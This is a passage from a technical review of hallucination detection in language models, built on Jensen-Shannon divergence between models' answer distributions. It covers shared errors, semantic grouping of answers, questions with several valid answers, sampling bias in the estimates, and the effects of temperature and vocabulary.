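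The labels may also lower the AUROC for recurring errors. A question is labeled a hallucination only if all three answers are wrong, so a question with one right answer and two different wrong ones is not, even though it has the maximum disagreement.

To reduce the circularity, the team kept the same groups but scored the full responses by overlap in wording or similarity in meaning. The gap in AUROC between the two kinds of error fell from 0.35–0.46 to 0.13–0.29 with the wording score and 0.08–0.26 with the meaning score. It remained positive in all 12 combinations, but both scores still compare the same three responses that defined the groups.

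A stricter test used only information from single runs of the diffusion models, such as their confidence just before choosing an answer token. The gap for LLaDA was then about 0.11, roughly a quarter of its original size. For Dream, the gap was statistically significant on only one of three question sets. Recurring errors still seem harder to detect, but the original AUROCs greatly exaggerate the difference.

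Recurring errors made up 59% to 77% of hallucinations for LLaDA, Qwen and Llama, but only 16% to 30% for Dream. Whether an error recurs therefore depends on the model as well as the question. On 248 questions, LLaDA made a recurring error and Dream also failed to give the right answer, but Dream's error was recurring on only 67 of them.

A model may also repeat an error even though it has learned the right answer. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) found such high-certainty hallucinations across several models and datasets. *HACK* (2025), which classifies hallucinations by knowledge and certainty, cites evidence that a model can answer a question correctly in one wording and incorrectly in another. Rewording a question can therefore expose some errors that repeated sampling misses.

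### Errors that several models share

In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, Bradley (2024) found that wrong answers to multiple-choice tests are systematically correlated across models. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured this on a larger scale in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using answers from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same option on questions both got wrong.

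| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

The expected rate assumes that a model picks at random among the wrong options when it makes an error. But one wrong option is often more plausible than the rest, so even two models with unrelated training would probably agree more often than expected. Shared training therefore probably doesn't explain all of the excess agreement. The cause makes no difference for a detector, because JSD is low whenever the models confidently choose the same wrong option.

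The share of agreed answers that are wrong also depends on how often the models fail on the same questions. Suppose two models each answer 80% of questions correctly and, when both are wrong, give the same answer 60% of the time. If their failures are independent, both are right on 64% of questions and they share a wrong answer on 2.4%, so about 4% of their agreed answers are wrong. If they fail together on 12% of questions, both are right on 72% and they share a wrong answer on 7.2%, so about 9% of their agreed answers are wrong.

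Kim and colleagues also tested treating agreement as correctness by grading models against the answers of one strong reference model. This overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the reference model, because mistakes they shared with it counted as right answers. The effect was especially strong for models from the same company as the reference model.

Tan and colleagues report much less overlap. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. This is compatible with the 60% on HELM because that figure covers only questions that both models got wrong, while the 9.6% is a share of all Qwen's self-consistent errors, including questions that Llama answered correctly. The answers were also free text, which allows many more wrong answers than a test with four options. For JSD over free-text answers, 9.6% is probably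 the better guide, but two models of similar ability might share more errors than this pair did.

### Why the same errors recur

The most obvious cause is shared training data. If a false claim is common on the web, models trained to predict similar web text will all learn to give it a high probability. Tan and colleagues suggest widespread misconceptions as a cause of self-consistent errors, along with biases from later supervised training, but they did not test either explanation.

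Models can also inherit errors from a common ancestor. In Kim and colleagues' regression on the Hugging Face data, a shared company raised agreement on errors by about 7 percentage points and a shared architecture by about 8, and similar size also raised it. On HELM, Llama 3.2 90B Vision, which builds on a text-only model, agreed with Llama 3.1 70B on 97% of the questions that both got wrong. Models from different companies can also share errors. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 agreed on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated link between them.

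More accurate models agreed on more of their errors, even after the regression controlled for company and architecture. This is possibly because models first stop making their own peculiar mistakes as they improve, which leaves the questions that mislead every model. Errors in the answer key could also contribute, because good models would agree on a correct answer that is marked wrong.

Another cause is training that concentrates probability on one answer. Kim and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wu and colleagues, which found that code written by a language model varied less than the code in its training data. The loss of variety was worse in models tuned on human ratings of their answers, and changing the temperature or the prompt did not remove it.

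Training that concentrates probability on one answer in each model can raise or lower the JSD between two models. If they give "Sydney" probabilities of 0.6 and 0.7, and further training raises both to 0.99, the JSD falls from 0.008 bits to zero. If training instead moves the probabilities from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.99 and 0.01, the JSD rises from 0.029 to 0.919 bits. Such training can therefore make conflicts between models easier to detect and shared errors harder to detect.

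### Testing the reply that a second model helps

If most confident errors are peculiar to one model, a second model should expose them. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, tested this with five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten tasks, including question answering, translation and summarization. They did not use JSD. They converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured the similarity of two answers by the cosine between their lists. Two quantities follow:

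own variation = 1 − mean similarity among the model's own answers

cross-model term = mean similarity among its own answers − mean similarity between its answers and those of the other models

Like JSD, the cross-model term is zero when all the models always give the same answer, and high when each model repeats a different one. However, it can be negative, which JSD cannot. Suppose identical answers have a similarity of 1 and different answers a similarity of 0. The tested model outputs "Sydney" 60% of the time and "Canberra" 40%, while a second model always outputs "Sydney". The mean similarity among the tested model's own answers is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, and their mean similarity to the second model's answers is 0.6. The cross-model term is therefore 0.52 − 0.6 = −0.08, while the JSD is 0.236 bits.

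Hamidieh and colleagues pooled the answers from all the tasks and selected the 5% with the least variation within a single model. In this group, the cross-model term was significantly higher on average for wrong answers than for right ones. This is direct evidence that comparison with other models can expose confident errors, but it does not show how many of them a detector would catch at a tolerable rate of false alarms. That would require an AUROC for the 5%, and Hamidieh and colleagues report AUROCs only for whole datasets and for all the answers together.

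Taking more samples from the same model did not work as well as using other models. On TriviaQA, the variation among a model's own answers had an average AUROC of 0.77 with 20 samples. The sum of this variation and the cross-model term had an AUROC of 0.89 with one answer from each of the five models. Over all tasks together, adding the cross-model term raised the AUROC from 0.707 to 0.746.

The gain was much smaller on TruthfulQA, where the AUROC rose from 0.533 to 0.557. These questions invite common misconceptions, so models probably share many errors on them, which would explain the small gain. Hamidieh and colleagues instead attribute it to the variety of acceptable answers, which makes correct answers differ from one another. Both explanations fit the result, and telling them apart would require counting how often the models gave the same false answer.

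Gorbett and Jana's *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* uses a test that takes less compute because the second model only reads the first model's answer. The second model's surprise is one divided by the length-normalised likelihood it assigns to that answer. The paper also tests the entropy of the second model's predictions at the same positions. The table gives AUROCs averaged over pairs of models, with "own entropy" meaning the entropy of the model that wrote the answer.

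| Questions | Own entropy | Second model's surprise | Second model's entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA with a source text | 0.732 | below 0.732 | 0.743 |
| TriviaQA without a source text | 0.779 | 0.750 | 0.738 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.584 | 0.623 | 0.621 |

The second model's surprise had its largest advantage over the first model's own entropy on MMLU, with an AUROC of 0.727 compared with 0.595. When Llama-3-8B read OLMo-7B's MMLU answers, its average surprise was nine times as high when only OLMo was wrong as in the other cases. OLMo's own entropy hardly differed between the cases. Llama's surprise did not rise in this way when both models were wrong, which is consistent with the argument from identical predictions.

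The second model can instead write its own answer, which is then compared with the first model's. This worked at least as well as measuring surprise. For pairs of models that differed in accuracy by more than five points, comparing answers had an AUROC of 0.756 on MMLU, against 0.749 for surprise, and 0.898 on GSM8K, against 0.623. A surprise score also penalises a correct answer that is worded unexpectedly. The main advantage of measuring surprise is that reading an answer takes far less computation than writing one.

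Tan and colleagues also trained a classifier on a second model's internal states as it read the answer. Combining its output with that of the classifier trained on the first model's states raised the average AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.81 to 0.86. When they tested the classifiers on a different dataset from the training one, the average AUROC rose from 0.75 to 0.83. A second model with only 3 billion parameters still improved detection of Qwen2.5-7B's errors. Unlike JSD, however, this method needs labelled answers.

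### When a second model stops helping

A second model adds little if it makes the same mistakes. In the clearest failure Gorbett and Jana report, Qwen-7B was used to check Mistral-7B's answers to TriviaQA questions. The two models differed in accuracy by only one percentage point. The AUROC was 0.42 for Qwen's surprise, which is worse than chance, and 0.847 for Mistral's own entropy. They attribute such failures to similar gaps in knowledge. But similar accuracy does not prove that two models share errors, and on MMLU some of the best results came from models of the same size but different families.

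Their results suggest that the task determines how capable the second model must be. On MMLU, the AUROC had no clear relation to the second model's lead in accuracy. On TriviaQA, it averaged 0.78 for pairs with a large lead and 0.59 for pairs with a small one. The second model can expose a wrong multiple-choice answer just by assigning more probability to another option, but it may need to be able to produce the correct name to expose a wrong one in free text.

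If the second model is much better, though, it is simpler to use its answer. Qwen-7B's surprisal detected Qwen-0.5B's errors on MMLU with an AUROC of 0.841, but Qwen-7B answered 72% of the questions correctly, compared with 42% for Qwen-0.5B.

Copies of one model are also poor substitutes for independent models. When Hamidieh and colleagues replaced the other models with copies of the tested model that had small random changes to their weights, the gains were smaller overall.

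It is unclear whether agreement between models will become less informative as they improve. Kim and colleagues found that accurate models share more of their errors, which suggests that it will. But Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that as models get larger, a larger share of the removable error in next-token prediction shows up as disagreement between them. Both trends could hold, because the first concerns wrong answers on multiple-choice tests and the second concerns probabilities over ordinary text. The multiple-choice result is more relevant to detecting false answers, but it covers only questions that both models got wrong. Better models are wrong together less often, so the share of agreed answers that are wrong could still fall.

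## Correct answers with high divergence

A detector that relies on JSD also flags some correct answers. Two models may word the same answer differently or choose different correct answers. The divergence may also come from a gap in the second model's knowledge that the first doesn't share.

### The same answer in different words

Suppose two models are asked for the capital of France, and one always answers "Paris" while the other always answers "The capital is Paris". Their first-token distributions have no outcome in common, so the JSD is 1 bit, the maximum. If both models are instead given the prefix "The capital is", they both predict "Paris" as the next word, and the JSD is close to zero. A detector that uses the highest token JSD would still treat this as a strong disagreement, even though the two answers differ only in wording.

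Differences in wording can outweigh the differences that matter. Wei and colleagues correlated uncertainty scores for seven models with the share of tests that the models' programs passed. A good score should have a strong negative correlation with that share. The entropy of the models' token predictions had correlations between −0.43 and +0.27, so for some models, programs with higher entropy tended to pass more tests. When the team grouped programs by behaviour and computed the entropy over the groups, the correlations were between −0.60 and −0.74. JSD over wordings has the same weakness as token entropy, because it counts two programs that differ only in their variable names as different outcomes.

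### Grouping answers by meaning

The usual remedy is to group the answers by meaning, as Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar did for semantic entropy in 2023. *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models* (2025) points out that earlier consistency scores could reach a perfect value only if the answers used identical wording. The 2023 version of semantic entropy adds up the probabilities of the sampled answers in each group. In 2024, Farquhar and colleagues added a version that uses each group's share of the sampled answers instead, which also works when a model's probabilities are hidden.

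The grouping relies on an entailment model, a classifier trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. It works as follows:

1. The first answer starts a class.
2. The entailment model compares the next answer with one representative of each existing class, in both directions.
3. If each sentence follows from the other, the answer joins that class. If it matches no class, it starts a new one.

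*Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives the example of a model that names the capital of Canada as "Toronto", "Montreal", "It's Vancouver" and "The answer is Toronto". Grouping the two Toronto answers lowers the entropy from 2 bits to 1.5. Two answers must imply each other to be grouped. "It is Paris" implies "It is a city in France", but not the reverse, so a one-way check could group the vague answer with the precise one.

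To compute JSD, one pools both models' answers and then groups them by meaning. If one model always answers "Paris" and the other always answers "The capital is Paris", both answers fall into one class and the JSD is zero. It would be 1 bit if each wording counted as a separate answer.

### Wrong splits and wrong merges

*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes two ways grouping can fail. Splitting one meaning into two classes inflates disagreement, and merging two meanings hides it. With JSD, the effect of a wrong split also depends on whether the models use the separated phrasings at different rates. The table shows what happens if the entailment model wrongly separates "Paris" from "The capital is Paris". With correct grouping, every value would be zero.

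| How often the two models use the long wording | Entropy within each model | JSD |
|---|---|---|
| 0% and 100% | 0 | 1 |
| 20% and 80% | 0.722 | 0.278 |
| 50% and 50% | 1 | 0 |

Wrongly splitting equivalent answers into separate groups raises the models' entropies but leaves JSD at zero if the models have the same phrasing habits. If each model has its own fixed style, the whole error appears as disagreement between them. JSD is therefore most vulnerable to bad grouping when the models come from different developers, which is also when their errors are most likely to be independent.

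Entailment models make few mistakes when grouping short factual answers. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) reports a grouping accuracy of 94% in an audit by a language model and human reviewers. Most errors were wordy refusals, such as "I am not sure, but...", that were wrongly split into separate groups. In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), an entailment model agreed with human labels about as well as a general-purpose language model did on the same task.

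Grouping answers by entailment can still work less well than matching their text when the answers are only a few words long. *Anchor and Check* (2026) normally counts two short answers as the same only if their text matches after minor clean-up. Switching to a small entailment model lowered the AUROC of every agreement-based method by 1.1 to 2.6 percentage points on two sets of factual questions. The team checked 200 merged pairs and found that 8% clearly should not have been merged. A stronger entailment model might do better.

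The same kind of grouping failed for programs. Wei and colleagues set a threshold at which the detector wrongly accepted 10% of failing programs. With entailment grouping, it also accepted only 10% of the working programs from Qwen3-8B, which is no better than guessing. Grouping by behaviour raised that to 62%. Changing "<" to "<=" can break a program while leaving its text almost the same, and an entailment model trained on ordinary sentences is unlikely to detect the difference.

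### Classes that are too coarse or too fine

Sorting answers into classes assumes that sameness is transitive, meaning that if A means the same as B, and B the same as C, then A means the same as C. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states this condition explicitly. *Intent Factored Generation* (2025) allows that a language model's judgments may break it. For example, a model might match "1865" with "about 1866", and "about 1866" with "1867", but not "1865" with "1867".

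The order of the answers can then change the JSD. Suppose one model always answers "1865", another "about 1866", and a third "1867". If "about 1866" comes first, the other two match it, so all three share a class and the JSD is zero. If "1865" comes first, "about 1866" joins its class but "1867" starts a new one, and the JSD is 0.918 bits.

*Intent Factored Generation* removes the effect of order by merging all answers connected by a chain of matches. But a long chain can join answers that have little in common. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) adds a claim to a class if it matches at least one member, then breaks up the larger classes.

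How fine the classes should be depends on the question. Two-way entailment puts "Paris" and "France" in different classes, which is right if the question asks for the city where a person was born. If it only asks where the person was born, both answers may be acceptable. *Intent Factored Generation* therefore lets users define "the same" for each task in the judge's prompt.

*SINdex* (2025) argues that entailment models struggle with degrees of similarity, and instead groups answers by numerical representations of their sentences. This method has its own weakness, since similar sentences can contradict each other. For example, "The capital of Australia is Sydney" and "The capital of Australia is Canberra" differ in only one word.

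### Long answers

Two paragraphs about the same person rarely contain exactly the same facts, so neither follows from the other. *Beyond Semantic Entropy* (2025) notes that newer models write longer answers, and that semantic entropy based on class shares becomes constant as the number of classes approaches the number of answers. JSD fails in the same way. If two models write ten answers each and all 20 land in separate classes, the entropy of the average is log₂ 20, each model's entropy is log₂ 10, and the JSD is the maximum of 1 bit, so a detector would flag every such question.

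Even when long answers fall into shared classes, a single score can't show which part of an answer is wrong. For example, an answer may give the right birthplace but the wrong date. Splitting answers into claims addresses this. *Embedding Graph Kernel Entropy (EGKE)* (2026) describes CLATTER as a method that splits answers this way and checks each factual claim separately.

*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) adapts semantic entropy to single claims. It draws 25 answers to the same prompt and sorts them into at most three classes, depending on whether they support the claim, contradict it or do neither. One could compute the JSD between two models over these classes, but omissions would count as disagreement. If all of one model's answers support a claim, while half of the other's support it and half leave it out, the JSD is 0.311 bits although no answer contradicts the claim. Excluding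 the answers that omit the claim would reduce the JSD to zero, but the estimate would rely on fewer answers.

### Several right answers

Perfect grouping doesn't help when the answers differ in meaning and are all correct. If two models are asked to name one princess in *Frozen*, one might give "Elsa" a probability of 0.9 and "Anna" 0.1, while the other gives the reverse. The JSD is 0.531 bits, as in case A, even though both names are correct.

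Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) tested uncertainty scores on questions of this kind in *The Illusion of Certainty*. They built two datasets, MAQA\* with 468 questions and AmbigQA\* with 2,553, and rephrased each question to ask for a single answer. They estimated how probable each valid answer should be by counting how often English Wikipedia states it, using a language model to check each passage. "Elsa" had 188 mentions and "Anna" had 91, which gives a reference distribution of (0.67, 0.33).

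They define a model's epistemic uncertainty as the KL divergence from the reference to the model's own distribution over meaning classes. They measure how well the scores rank questions by this divergence using concordance, which works like AUROC.

The team tested the probability of the most likely answer, semantic entropy, and SAR, which weights tokens and answers by their relevance. They also tested iterative prompting, which feeds earlier answers back to the model, and two probes trained on internal states. The last score, which they call mutual information, is the JSD between Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 14B, weighted equally. The table averages the results over the base and instruction-tuned versions of these models.

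| Score | TriviaQA (one right answer) | MAQA\* | AmbigQA\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSD between three models | 0.86 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| SAR | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Iterative prompting | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Probability of the most likely answer | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Neural network probe | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Linear probe | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.57 |

JSD was the best score on questions with one right answer and the worst on MAQA\*, where it was no better than guessing. Its performance fell less on AmbigQA\*. This fits a finding in *MAQA* (2024), the source of MAQA\*, that most AmbigQA questions actually call for a single answer.

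Tomov and colleagues also explain the result mathematically. JSD can't exceed the entropy of the average distribution, so a high JSD means the average is spread out. With two possible answers, a JSD of 0.531 bits means the average gives neither of them more than about 0.88. A high JSD therefore guarantees some error if only one answer is right, but not if both are. In the *Frozen* example, the two models average to (0.5, 0.5), which is only 0.085 bits from the reference distribution, even though the JSD is high.

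When questions had many equally common answers, several uncertainty scores did worse than random guessing. On such questions, a model that spreads its probability across the answers is much closer to the reference distribution than a confident model is.

### What the drop means for catching errors

A model can be far from the reference distribution and still be right. One question in MAQA\* asks for one essential component of the fire triangle, and heat, fuel and oxygen are about equally common in Wikipedia. A model that always answers "oxygen" is always right. But Tomov and colleagues assign a probability of 0.01 to each answer the model never produces. This puts the model about as far from the reference as one that assigns a probability of 0.11 to the only right answer to another question. Their results therefore show that JSD doesn't measure how well a model knows the whole range of answers,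 but not that JSD can't detect false ones.

In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) tested error detection more directly by accepting any valid answer as correct. They wrote 539 questions in three versions: one with a single right answer, one with several, and one too vague to answer. They discarded answers, starting with the most uncertain, and measured how much the accuracy of the rest improved, on a scale where random discarding scores 0 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

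All 16 methods did worse on questions with several right answers. Semantic entropy fell from 0.589 to 0.429, and the model's stated confidence fell from 0.611 to 0.262. None of the methods compares different models, so the test doesn't cover JSD between models. Still, semantic entropy kept most of its value, which suggests that having several right answers weakens error detection but doesn't eliminate it.

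### Why well-informed models still disagree

In principle, JSD should handle questions with several right answers better than entropy does. If every model had learned to assign "Elsa" a probability of 0.67 and "Anna" 0.33, the JSD would be zero, and all 0.915 bits of entropy would count as uncertainty within the models. JSD would then be high only if at least one model had not learned this distribution.

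Real models fall short of this, but differences between training texts probably explain only part of the gap. Tomov and colleagues built their reference distributions from three text collections and computed the JSD between them. The averages were between 0.05 and 0.10, or 0.07 to 0.14 bits if they used natural logarithms as in the rest of the paper, far below the 0.531 bits of the *Frozen* example. However, they left out questions for which a collection never mentioned one of the answers, and those would have had a higher JSD.

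Instruction tuning probably contributes more. Tomov and colleagues found that the tuned models had zero entropy on most questions, even those with several right answers. Two models may both have learned the 0.67–0.33 split and then settled on different names during tuning, which gives a JSD of 1 bit even though both answers are correct.

Larger models came closer to the reference distributions, but this made entropy a worse predictor of their errors. With Gemma 3 on MAQA\*, the concordance of semantic entropy fell from 0.69 for the 1-billion-parameter model to 0.52 for the 27-billion-parameter one. Tomov and colleagues suggest that small models often haven't learned any right answer and produce arbitrary ones, so a spread of answers does indicate missing knowledge. In a large model, the spread more often reflects the real range of valid answers.

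Ambiguous questions can also produce high divergence between correct answers. "Who won the World Cup in 2023?" could refer to women's football, rugby or cricket. Goloburda and colleagues found that models almost never asked for clarification and instead answered one reading confidently, so the uncertainty scores computed from a single model were too low. If one model answers "Spain" and another "South Africa", both may be right, the first about women's football and the second about rugby, and the JSD is 1 bit. The flag is useful here because the user needs to clarify the question.

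### A weak or unusual comparison model

Disagreement with a weak model is poor evidence of error. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly, and a second model makes errors independently of the first and never gives the same wrong answer. The table shows what happens if the detector flags every disagreement.

| Accuracy of the second model | Questions flagged | Flagged answers that are wrong | AUROC |
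|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 19% | 53% | 0.95 |
| 60% | 46% | 22% | 0.80 |

Both versions catch every error by the first model. But with the weaker comparison model, nearly four in five flags are false alarms.

Few studies directly test a weak comparison model. When Wei and colleagues paired gpt-oss-120B with the smaller gpt-oss-20B, the correlation between uncertainty and correctness stayed at about −0.67. When they paired gpt-oss-20B with a model from another family, the correlation strengthened from −0.60 to −0.71. The first pairing may not have helped because gpt-oss-20B was weaker or because it made similar errors. They also averaged correctness over both models' programs, so a failure by the weaker model counts as an error to detect, not as a false alarm about the stronger one.

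The two models' entropies can help identify a comparison model that lacks the relevant knowledge. If the first model gives "Canberra" a probability of 1 and the second gives "Canberra" and "Sydney" 0.5 each, the JSD is 0.311 bits. The second model's entropy of 1 bit reflects an even split between the two cities, so its output is little evidence against "Canberra". If the second model instead gives "Sydney" a probability of 1, both entropies are zero, and neither the entropies nor the JSD can show which model is wrong.

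Training can also cause disagreement unrelated to knowledge. A cautious model may refuse a medical question that another answers correctly. The refusal forms its own meaning class, so the JSD can reach 1 bit. Treating refusals as missing answers avoids this false alarm. *Propaganda AI* (2025) deliberately looks for such differences, using divergence between models' answers to find the outlier on a given prompt. It uses the result only to decide what people should inspect, not to certify which answer is correct.

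### What to do with a high score

The right response to high divergence depends on its cause, which a single JSD value can't identify. Goloburda and colleagues recommend that a system decline to answer or consult an outside source when it lacks the necessary knowledge, and ask for clarification when the question is vague. When several answers are valid, any of them will do.

A quick first check is to read the answers side by side, which shows whether they differ only in wording or whether one is a refusal. Asking a model whether the question is ambiguous is less reliable. Shi, Castellucci and colleagues report in *Ambiguity Detection and Uncertainty Calibration for Question Answering with Large Language Models* that earlier methods based on such prompts mostly did no better than guessing. A system can instead test several clarified versions of the question, as Hou and colleagues do. In *Localizing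 Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values*, Lee, Yoon and Lee (2026) try to locate the part of the question that causes the uncertainty, which would show the user what to clarify.

If the cause of the disagreement is still unknown, it is safest to look up both answers in a reliable source, which can reveal that one is false, that both are valid or that the question has more than one reading. If no source is available, the system can show both answers with a note that the models disagree. This is only a minor inconvenience to the user if both are right, and it avoids replacing a correct answer with a weaker model's.

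## Errors of estimation, scaling and evaluation

Some high JSDs come from the calculation rather than from the models or the question. Ten sampled answers give only a rough estimate of a model's distribution, and an interface may return only part of it. Changing the units or temperature can also move a JSD across a threshold. Experiments that test JSD can be wrong too, because their results depend on how researchers decide which answers are false.

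### Two samples from one distribution

Suppose two models each answer "yes" to a question with a probability of 0.5, so the true JSD between them is zero. If the first answers "yes" in six of ten samples and the second does in four of ten, the estimated JSD is 0.029 bits. When the true value is zero, sampling error can only raise the estimate, because JSD is never negative.

The average size of this error follows from a known error in entropy. *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* (2026) gives its leading term: with r possible outcomes and n answers, the entropy of the observed shares is too low by about (r − 1)/2n nats. The average of two models rests on 2n answers, so its entropy is too low by only half as much. JSD subtracts the models' own entropies from the entropy of the average, and is therefore too high by

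(r − 1)/2n − (r − 1)/4n = (r − 1)/4n

When two sets of ten answers come from the same fair coin, their true JSD is zero, but the estimated JSD averages about 0.025 nats, or 0.036 bits. This is larger than the true JSD of 0.029 bits between two models that answer "yes" with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information* (2026) describes the same upward error, which shrinks in proportion to 1/n for sample size n, for mutual information in general.

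The table compares the formula with the actual average for two sets of ten answers from one distribution, in bits.

| Equally likely answers | Formula | Actual average JSD |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.036 | 0.039 |
| 8 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| 1,000 | 36 | 0.99 |

The formula fails when there are many more possible answers than samples, because JSD can't exceed 1 bit. With 1,000 equally likely answers, two sets of ten samples share no answers about 90% of the time. The JSD is then exactly 1 bit, although both sets come from the same distribution.

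Comparing more models makes the error larger. For K models with n answers each, the same reasoning gives an error of (K − 1)(r − 1)/(2Kn), so the error in the coin example rises from 0.036 bits with two models to 0.063 bits with eight.

*Detecting dynamical changes in time series by using the Jensen Shannon Divergence* (2017) points out that the JSD between two similar sequences depends on their length and the number of possible symbols. A fixed threshold is therefore easier to exceed on some questions than on others. Two models that spread their answers evenly over the same eight meanings will often exceed a threshold of 0.3 bits, even though their underlying distributions are the same. This could improve error detection, since models that spread their answers over many meanings are often wrong, but the improvement would come from uncertainty within each model rather than disagreement between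 them.

Drawing more answers reduces the error. For two samples from the same source, *Permutation Jensen-Shannon distance* (2022) reports that the expected JSD falls in proportion to 1/n, while its square root, the Jensen-Shannon distance, falls only as 1/√n. Going from 10 answers to 100 therefore cuts the JSD to about a tenth and the distance to about a third.

The error in estimated JSD shrinks more slowly when a few outcomes are common and very many are rare, as with words in English. In *Similarity of symbol frequency distributions with heavy tails*, Gerlach, Font-Clos and Altmann (2015) analysed the case where the k-th most common outcome has a probability proportional to k^−γ, with γ above 1. With n samples, the error then shrinks as n^−(1 − 1/γ), so if γ is 1.5, halving it takes eight times as many samples. They tried four ways of estimating entropy, including one that corrects for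 the leading error, and the error shrank at this slow rate for all four. Answers counted by wording probably have a similar long tail, which is another reason to group them by meaning.

*Bayesian Entropy Estimation for Countable Discrete Distributions* (2013) lists several corrections for entropy. The simplest correction for JSD subtracts (r − 1)/4n, but r, the number of possible answers, is usually unknown because some of them never appear in the sample. The corrected JSD can also be negative.

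Instead of correcting the JSD value, one can test whether it is larger than chance would produce. If all samples come from one distribution, twice the total number of answers times the JSD in nats roughly follows a chi-square distribution. *Monoparametric family of metrics derived from classical Jensen-Shannon divergence* (2017) gives the degrees of freedom as the number of outcomes minus one, times the number of samples minus one. For two sets of ten yes/no answers, chance alone produces a JSD above about 0.14 bits only 5% of the time. Seven "yes" answers from one model and three from the other give 0.119 bits, so this gap could be due to chance. The approximation is rough for such small samples. A more direct test is to pool all the answers, split them at random into two sets many times, and count how often the JSD is at least as high as the original.

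### Hidden probabilities and different vocabularies

Next-token probabilities read directly from a model have no sampling error. But some interfaces return probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, so anyone computing the JSD must decide how to handle the rest.

Suppose two models continue the sentence "A large Australian city is". The first assigns a probability of 0.6 to "Sydney", 0.2 to "Melbourne", 0.15 to "Brisbane" and 0.05 to all other tokens combined. The second assigns the same probabilities, except that those of "Melbourne" and "Brisbane" are swapped. If the interface returns only the top two tokens, it shows "Sydney" and "Melbourne" for the first model and "Sydney" and "Brisbane" for the second, omitting 0.2 of the total probability in each case.

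| Treatment of the missing probability | JSD in bits |
|---|---|
| None missing (full distributions) | 0.005 |
| Ignore it and rescale the listed tokens to total one | 0.25 |
| Treat it as one extra outcome, "other" | 0.2 |
| Merge every token that is not on both lists | 0 |

Rescaling and adding an "other" outcome both treat "Melbourne" as impossible for the second model, although it was that model's third most likely token. Merging every token that is not on both lists into one outcome gives a lower limit on the true JSD, since merging outcomes can never raise JSD. The listed probabilities are compatible with any true value from 0 to 0.4 bits, and the value is highest if the models share no token except "Sydney". The choice of method hardly matters if the lists cover 99.9% of the probability, so the share they leave out is worth reporting.

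Models from different developers usually have different vocabularies, so their token distributions are not directly comparable. One model may treat "Canberra" as a single token while another splits it into "Can" and "berra". If each gives its first token a probability of 0.9, matching tokens by their text produces a large divergence, even though both models are about to write the same word. Matching tokens by their number in the vocabulary is worse, because the same number can stand for unrelated words.

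If two models have different vocabularies, their probabilities have to be mapped to the same outcomes before they can be compared. One way is to compare whole words by multiplying the probabilities of their pieces. If the second model gives "Can" a probability of 0.90 and "berra" 0.99 after it, "Canberra" gets 0.89. This takes extra computation because every candidate word has to be scored. No mapping is needed if the models share a vocabulary or if whole answers are compared as text, but comparing whole answers brings back the sampling error.

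### The ceiling

JSD stops rising once two distributions have no outcome in common. If one model is certain that a war ended in 1865, the JSD is 1 bit whether the other is certain of 1866 or of 1492. Gerlach and colleagues show that if two distributions are identical except that some outcomes in one are replaced by new ones in the other, each replacement adds to the JSD in proportion to the outcome's probability. Replacing an answer that has a probability of 0.3 adds 0.3 bits, however close in meaning the new answer is.

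KL divergence has no upper limit, but it doesn't measure distance in meaning either, since it is infinite for both pairs of years. Researchers often avoid infinite values by giving unseen answers a small probability, which then largely determines the result. If each model gives the other's year a probability of 0.001 and its own year the rest, the KL divergence is 9.9 bits. Lowering 0.001 to 0.000001 raises it to 19.9 bits, while the JSD barely changes, from 0.989 bits to just under 1.

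Measures based on similarity between answers can distinguish the two pairs of years, but their reliability depends on the quality of the similarity score. For example, the cross-model term of Hamidieh and colleagues subtracts the similarity between models from the similarity within one model. If each model always repeats its own year, and "1865" has a similarity of 0.9 to "1866" and 0.2 to "1492", the term is 0.1 for the first pair and 0.8 for the second.

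Whether the ceiling matters depends on the task. Someone who needs the exact year is equally misled by 1866 and 1492, so JSD loses no useful information. For an estimate of a population or a price, a small error is much better than a large one, so a similarity measure is more useful.

### Temperature, units and thresholds

Temperature changes the distributions that JSD compares. The table shows the JSD, in bits, for two pairs of models on a yes/no question. The column headings give each model's probability of "yes" at a temperature of 1.

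| Temperature | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.9 and 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.189 | 0.032 |
| 1 | 0.531 | 0.091 |
| 0.5 | 0.905 | 0.141 |
| 0.1 | 1.000 | 0.009 |

For the first pair, whose preferred answers differ, lowering the temperature raises the JSD to its maximum. For the second pair, the JSD first rises and then falls almost to zero, because both models end up giving "yes" nearly all the probability. Therefore, no fixed formula can convert a threshold chosen at one temperature into one for another.

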